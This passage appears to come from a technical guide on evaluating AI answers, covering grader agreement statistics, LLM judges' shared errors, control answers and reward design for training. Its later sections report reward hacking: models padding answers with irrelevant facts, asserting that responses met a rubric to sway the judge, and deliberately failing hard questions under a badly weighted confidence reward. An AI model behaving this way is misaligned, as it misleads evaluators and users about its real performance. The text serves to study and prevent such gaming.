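Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, so the graders agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. If each grader had accepted half of the responses and they had still agreed on 84%, the expected agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.68. A tester should therefore report how often each verdict occurred along with the agreement.

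Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two graders and to numerical scores, where it can count a gap of seven points as worse than a gap of one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The Thai examiners' alpha was 0.36 over all 15 answers, but that figure alone doesn't show where the problem was. Alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the three questions, and −0.34 on the five answers to the question with the unclear rule.

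Automatic graders can be much less reliable than people, even when people agree only moderately with each other. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,323 pairs of long answers and had two people decide which answer in each pair was better according to an expert reference, or declare a tie. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.65. Three other people with doctorates matched the final labels 79.9% of the time on average, while the best automatic method in the main comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, matched them 60.9% of the time.

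The judges that Fan and colleagues tested were especially poor at recognising ties. Even the best of them, GPT-4o, identified only 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. If two models gave the same answer in different words, a judge like this would probably declare one the winner. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### Why agreement is not validity

High agreement shows that graders apply the same standard, but the standard may be a poor one. For example, two graders who always accept wrong answers and reject correct ones have a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement.

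In the Thai study, for example, the three language models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined most closely reached an alpha of 0.77 on the same 15 answers, about twice the examiners' figure. The models agreed more than the examiners did largely because none of them adopted the strict examiner's view of the missing citation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tried 26 judges in all. Of these, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the two more generous examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's view.

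The rules allowed either reading, so the strict examiner was not necessarily wrong. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the average examiner will side with the majority, perhaps without knowing that the examiners disagreed. The alphas are also very uncertain because there were only 15 answers. The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the verdicts of three ordinary judges on 84 cases where Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, had made its most confident errors. The three judges repeated Jev's error in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. On every set of responses with graded scales, the judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

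Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. Several people had rated the response in most of these cases (72), and they disagreed with each other in 62 of those. The judges may also have read the criteria in a reasonable way that differed from the raters' unwritten conventions. But the judges also shared errors on some cases where all the raters agreed, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

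Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of responses. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on 10.4%, but if they always make the same errors, it is still wrong on 20%. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was significantly more accurate than its best member.

A coefficient called KR-20, which psychologists use to measure whether the items on a test rank people consistently, is also a poor substitute for validity. It needs only one round of grading and no correct labels, but it can be almost the same whether or not the verdicts contain errors. Zhu got 0.522 from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the science answers, and verdicts with no errors gave 0.523.

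The coefficient was low because the answers differed little in quality, not because of the judge. KR-20 rises when some responses are much better than others, since a response that earns one point then tends to earn the rest. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the responses differed in quality. A tester who uses such a coefficient should also calculate it from correct labels for the same responses. If the two values are close, the coefficient is weak evidence of how reliable the judge is.

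### Submitting answers of known quality

A more direct way to test a judge is to give it responses whose correct scores the tester knows. For each of their 81 law cases, Zubaer and colleagues submitted three such controls to a panel of three judges. The panel gave 100 to the expert solution to the case, and 0 both to the expert solution to a different case and to a response that merely repeated the facts. The panel was therefore not giving marks just for good legal prose or for using the right names and dates.

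As Zubaer and colleagues point out, these controls are easy. The judges had the correct solution, so they needed no legal skill to notice that a response was about another case. The controls test only the two ends of the scale, but most models score in the middle. The three judges' average marks for the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, differed by up to 20.4 points, compared with at most 4.6 points for each of the four weakest models.

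Harder controls should differ from a good response in one respect only. Here is a possible set for the inspector's question:

| Control | What a valid judge should do |
|---|---|
| Answer B in different words | Give it the same score as B |
| A warranted answer about another wedding | Reject it |
| The three documents copied out with no conclusion | Reject it |
| Answer B with the added claim that the laboratory cleared the rice | Score it below B |
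| Answer B after the survey has been reversed | Score it below an answer that puts the rice first |

The tester should report the results for each control separately. A judge that rejects everything would pass the second and third controls, and one that accepts everything would pass the first, so an average over all five could hide a serious fault.

It also helps to know how well a program could do without reading the responses. In one set of AI assistants' replies that Rao and Callison-Burch used, giving every reply the same fixed marks matched 60.0% of the human labels. Jev and the three ordinary judges all did worse. In a set of answers to Reddit questions, a program that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer was right 68.1% of the time, and no judge's accuracy differed significantly from that. A score of 68% there would therefore be no evidence that a judge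 had understood the answers.

### Correcting the human labels

When a judge disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) tests programs that check claims in long research reports written by AI. To check the human labels, the researchers gave specialists a hidden set of claims with known answers. Working alone, the specialists labeled only 60.8% of them correctly.

The team then used a fact-checking program to challenge the labels. Under the method in Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a program whose verdict differs from a label must supply evidence and a written argument. An auditor, who may be a human expert, compares this with the reasons for the original label and changes the label if the challenge is stronger. After three rounds of audits, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The audits were more effective than the first round of labelling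 and took less time, about a third of the experts' total.

Suppose an expert labels "the chicken salad" as the warranted answer to the inspector's question. A program could flag the label as doubtful because the laboratory never cleared the rice. The auditor would only have to check that reason against the report, which is easier than working through all three documents.

Revising labels this way could gradually make a benchmark favour the programs that challenge it. To limit this, *DeepFact* calls for experts to recheck the labels once the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. An audit also starts only when a program's verdict differs from the label, so if the expert and the program both overlooked the rice, nobody would check that label. A tester should therefore also audit a random sample of the undisputed labels.

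## Combining the measures without rewarding empty strategies

Even with a reliable judge, a tester gets several scores for each answer and often has to pick one winner. Answer B, the warranted one, can rank first or third depending on how the tester combines the scores.

### The five answers side by side

The table shows scores for the five wedding answers, with "the chicken salad" as the reference answer. The support and coverage scores are the ones calculated earlier, except that E now gets full marks for support, as it would from a grader that checks only for unsupported claims. Specificity is the share of the original 4 bits of uncertainty that the answer removes, whether or not the documents justify removing them. Commitment is 1 for any substantive answer.

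| Answer | Reference match | Support | Coverage | Specificity | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the chicken salad | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B: the chicken salad or the rice, the first likelier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C: something on the buffet | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D: the chicken salad, with four background facts | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| E: no conclusion is possible | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

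A gets full marks for reference match, specificity and commitment by guessing. D makes the same guess, but adds background facts that raise its support score from 0 to 0.8. C and E get full marks for support by claiming little or nothing. Coverage is the only measure on which B alone scores highest.

If the tester averages all five columns, D comes first with 0.92, A second with 0.76 and B third with 0.75. B loses only because the reference answer names a single dish, so the comparisons below leave out reference match.

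### Averages, products, thresholds and profiles

The next table shows three ways to combine the other four scores. The threshold rule requires every statement to have support and the response to commit to something. It then ranks passing responses by specificity and uses coverage to break ties.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | D with 17 background facts | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.700 | 0.938 | 0.775 | 0.900 | 0.936 | 0.350 |
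| Product | 0 | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.640 | 0.756 | 0 |
| Threshold, then specificity | Fails | 0.75 | 0.50 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Averaging lets a strength make up for a weakness, so A gets 0.7 although nothing supports its only statement. Multiplication prevents this because a single zero makes the product zero, but it doesn't prevent padding. If D includes 17 background facts, 17 of its 18 statements have support, and it scores higher than B under multiplication and just below B under averaging. Three more facts would put D ahead under averaging too.

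Padding doesn't help D under the threshold rule, because its conclusion still lacks support. But under this rule, one mistake by the grader can fail a good response. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of supported statements, and its mistakes are independent, a response with 20 supported statements passes only about 36% of the time. Requiring support for only 90% of statements would let the padded version of D pass, and it would then beat B on specificity. It is safer to require full support for the conclusion and accept a lower share of supported statements in the background.

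A tester can also publish the separate scores as a profile. This shows developers whether a model guesses like A or says too little like C, which a single number wouldn't show. But a profile doesn't rank the models, and some readers will average the scores anyway. Training also usually needs one number for each response. A sensible compromise is to publish the profile next to a score with a threshold.

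### Testing a score with trivial strategies

Before relying on a score, a tester can check how much it rewards responses that take no thought. A short program can produce each of the following responses for every question in a benchmark.

| Strategy | Average | Product | Threshold, then specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0.35 | 0 | Fails |
| Always hedge ("Something they ate may have caused it") | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
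| Copy out the documents, with a grader that draws the conclusion itself | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Copy out the documents, with a grader that requires a stated conclusion | 0.35 | 0 | Fails |
| Name one dish and add 20 safe facts | 0.94 | 0.76 | Fails |
| Answer B, for comparison | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A tester should reject any measure under which one of these strategies matches or beats warranted answers over the whole benchmark. The average and the product both fail because of padding. The threshold rule passes only if the grader requires a stated conclusion. Results should cover the whole benchmark because abstaining is the right response to some questions. The mix of questions also affects the result, as in Aggarwal's case, where always declining would have beaten the training target.

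Copying is the hardest strategy to stop because judges often fill in what a response leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classifies 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. In 17.9% of them, the judge inferred a claim that the response never stated.

A tester can also make small edits to ordinary answers and see how the score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this with answers to 300 clinical cases, scored by adding up points for separate criteria. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed its score by about one point, so deleting the key advice mattered no more to the score than rewording. The test requires no model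 training, and it revealed a weakness that training later exploited.

### Rewards for answers, abstentions and errors

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question and a program gives each one a score, called a reward. Training then makes higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. Over many rounds, the model can learn to exploit a weakness in the score that no tester thought of.

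The simplest way to discourage guessing is to give abstentions their own reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and compared this scheme with other rewards for abstaining. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions using retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
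|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1, the same as an error | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

When training penalized abstentions as heavily as errors, the model stopped abstaining. Wei, Yang and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining, which gave the highest score for correct answers minus wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as 0. If a user valued each abstention at half a correct answer, the version trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The reward should therefore reflect what an abstention is worth to the model's users.

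A fixed reward for abstaining can also make a model abstain too early. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" at the start of training, when many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions. Abstentions always score higher than errors in these groups, so the model may learn to abstain before it has found any correct answers.

If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to follow whatever confidence target the user states, using the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The model in an earlier, failed attempt abstained equally often at every target.

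The cause was a routine step in the training method that divides the rewards in each group by their spread. Suppose half the responses in a group abstain and half are wrong. A wrong answer gets −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After the method subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread, a wrong answer counts as −1 in both cases, so the model can't learn that errors are worse at the higher target. He, He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate training.

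As the target accuracy rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the highest target. On SimpleQA Verified, where it could answer very few questions correctly, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average.

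A model can reduce the shortfall simply by abstaining, so He, He and colleagues also used a score that gives credit for correct answers. A rival method, in which the model states its confidence and a separate rule decides whether to show the answer, had a larger shortfall than theirs (0.090 against 0.013) but a higher score (0.235 against 0.214). Neither training method rewards answer B, because the model can only give one answer or abstain.

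### Confidence rewards and deliberate errors

Training a model to state accurate confidence can teach it to get questions wrong. Suppose the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, where c is the stated confidence:

reward = −(1 − c)² for a correct answer, or −c² for a wrong one

Under this reward, a model with a 50% chance of being right can earn at most −0.25 on average by trying to answer. It can earn 0 by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, because the reply counts as wrong and the confidence correctly predicts that. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with this reward on four sets of questions, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all of them.

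If each correct answer adds 1 point, a model that has probability p of being right and states that probability honestly scores p² on average. That is never worse than the 0 it would get for a deliberate error. But if the Brier part counts double, the average becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better by failing hard questions on purpose.

Tan and colleagues found this pattern on a set of questions with some of the source material removed. Accuracy was 53% on easy questions, 23% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63%, 43% and 21% for a model trained only for correct answers.

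A reward that is sound in theory can still be too weak for a model to learn from. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the reward that averages p² to train a model to forecast news events. The model replied "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. When p, the chance of being right, is 10%, an honest attempt earns only 0.01 on average. Adding another point for each correct answer raises this average to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" replies fell to about 4% after this change.

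### Factuality rewards and padded answers

Rewarding the share of supported statements can produce answers like C and D. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long factual answers, using several versions of this reward. They had a judge compare each answer with the original model's answer, and they measured detail by counting supported statements.

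| Reward | Share supported | Supported statements | Judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail as well as support raised both figures more than rewarding support alone, but the judge rated the resulting answers worst because the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that a model could even answer every question with the same Wikipedia article.

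Adding a reward for relevance largely solved the problem. Some of that improvement is expected, because the relevance reward also came from comparing answers with the original model's, although with a different judge. No people checked the results.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead gave a response a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicted the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A reward based on the share of supported statements had led to vaguer text and lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward lowered it only to 53.9. In biographies, the model mostly dropped incorrect statements. The average number of statements fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

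This reward also allows an empty strategy, because a very short response contains little to contradict. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour, their models began producing such responses, and a stronger penalty prevented this. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against the opposite fault, excessive length, by combining a checklist of facts with a score for general quality and a length penalty.

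Checking only for contradictions would not teach a model to give answer B. Nothing in the wedding documents contradicts "the chicken salad", so A and D would both earn full marks. The reward would also have to count excluding the rice without support as an error.

### Rubric rewards and missed decisions

Models trained on rubrics can learn to earn points without improving their answers, even though rubrics seem to reward what matters in an open-ended answer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific rubrics, using either a weak or a strong judge. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that the three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common grading mistake was giving full credit to a response that met only one part of a requirement, such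 as naming only the chicken salad when the rubric asked for both dishes.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same study, a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric points were for including something, so the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and its factual accuracy and relevance declined.

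*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces part of this to adding up rubric points. In medicine, training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the score on the physicians' criteria, so length alone wasn't the cause.

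The remedy was to group related criteria and give credit only if a response met every one in the group and avoided a stated serious failure. This raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the physicians' score to 36.8, though the untrained model still did much better on the physicians' criteria. A language model, rather than doctors, did the scoring. The damage also depends on the subject. In writing tasks, judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model. For the inspector's question, a group could require a response to name both dishes, put the chicken salad first and avoid calling it certain. Mentioning the laboratory report would then no longer make up for omitting the rice.

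Some models learn to appeal to the judge more directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its responses met the rubric, even when they lacked the required explanation. A keyword search flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 responses. One remedy is to instruct the judge to ignore them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a broader approach, leaving out some criteria at random at each step so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

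All these experiments used small or medium-sized models, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, testers have good reason to keep some criteria out of training, because in several of the experiments the score used for training improved while the answers got worse.

### Forecasting as an outside check

Testers can check forecasts against actual outcomes, without depending on anyone's reading of the evidence. They limit the evidence to what was available by a certain date, have the model answer, and later compare its answer with what happened. For example, the question of who would become Ukraine's next prime minister in July 2025 has many possible answers, and the model has to think of the candidates itself.

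Chandak and colleagues generated such questions from news articles. More than 40% of the questions they selected at first contained the answer, so they rewrote or removed them, and a version trained without this step got worse at forecasting. Their final test had 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. Models could read news only up to a month before each outcome. They gave one short answer and a probability, q, and another model checked whether the answer matched the outcome:

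score = 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, or −q² for a wrong one

On this score, their trained model, with 8 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Both are now old.

If the inspector's question were a forecast, answer A would give the chicken salad a probability of 1, and B would give it 0.75. The scores would be:

| Answer | If it was the chicken salad | If it was the rice | Average at three to one |
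|---|---|---|---|
| A, stated as certain | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| B, stated as 75% | 0.94 | −0.56 | 0.56 |

On a single question, A outscores B three times in four, although only B is warranted. B would not become a bad answer if the rice turned out to be the cause, because the documents left that possible. Over many questions with the same odds, answers like A would need to be right more than 87.5% of the time to outscore answers like B, but they would be right only about 75% of the time.

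With many outcomes, evaluators can also test calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 unrelated forecasts a 75% probability, between about 67 and 83 of them should come true. As *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out, a good average score doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, because an overconfident model can score well by separating likely events from unlikely ones. That benchmark, which uses yes-or-no questions and an archive of what had been published by a past date, therefore reports calibration separately.

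A trivial strategy can also achieve good calibration. If 40% of the events in a test happen, a model that answers "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the user distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which scores probabilities for a list of outcomes, notes that assigning equal probabilities to K possible outcomes produces an error of 1 − 1/K, so a useful model needs a lower error than that. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asks for ranges on 1,000 numerical questions and measures both how often the ranges contain the answer and how narrow they are, because a wide enough range would always contain it.

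Much of the recent work avoids open-ended questions. FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week, includes them at its two hardest levels. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) leaves those levels out of its main comparison, and *AlphaBet* (2026) leaves free-form answers out of its Brier scores. Chandak and colleagues score free-form answers, but only short ones, usually a name or a place, and they count only the model's top choice. They left out longer forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. An outcome can therefore test the inspector's answer, "the chicken salad, at 75%", but not the reasoning behind it.
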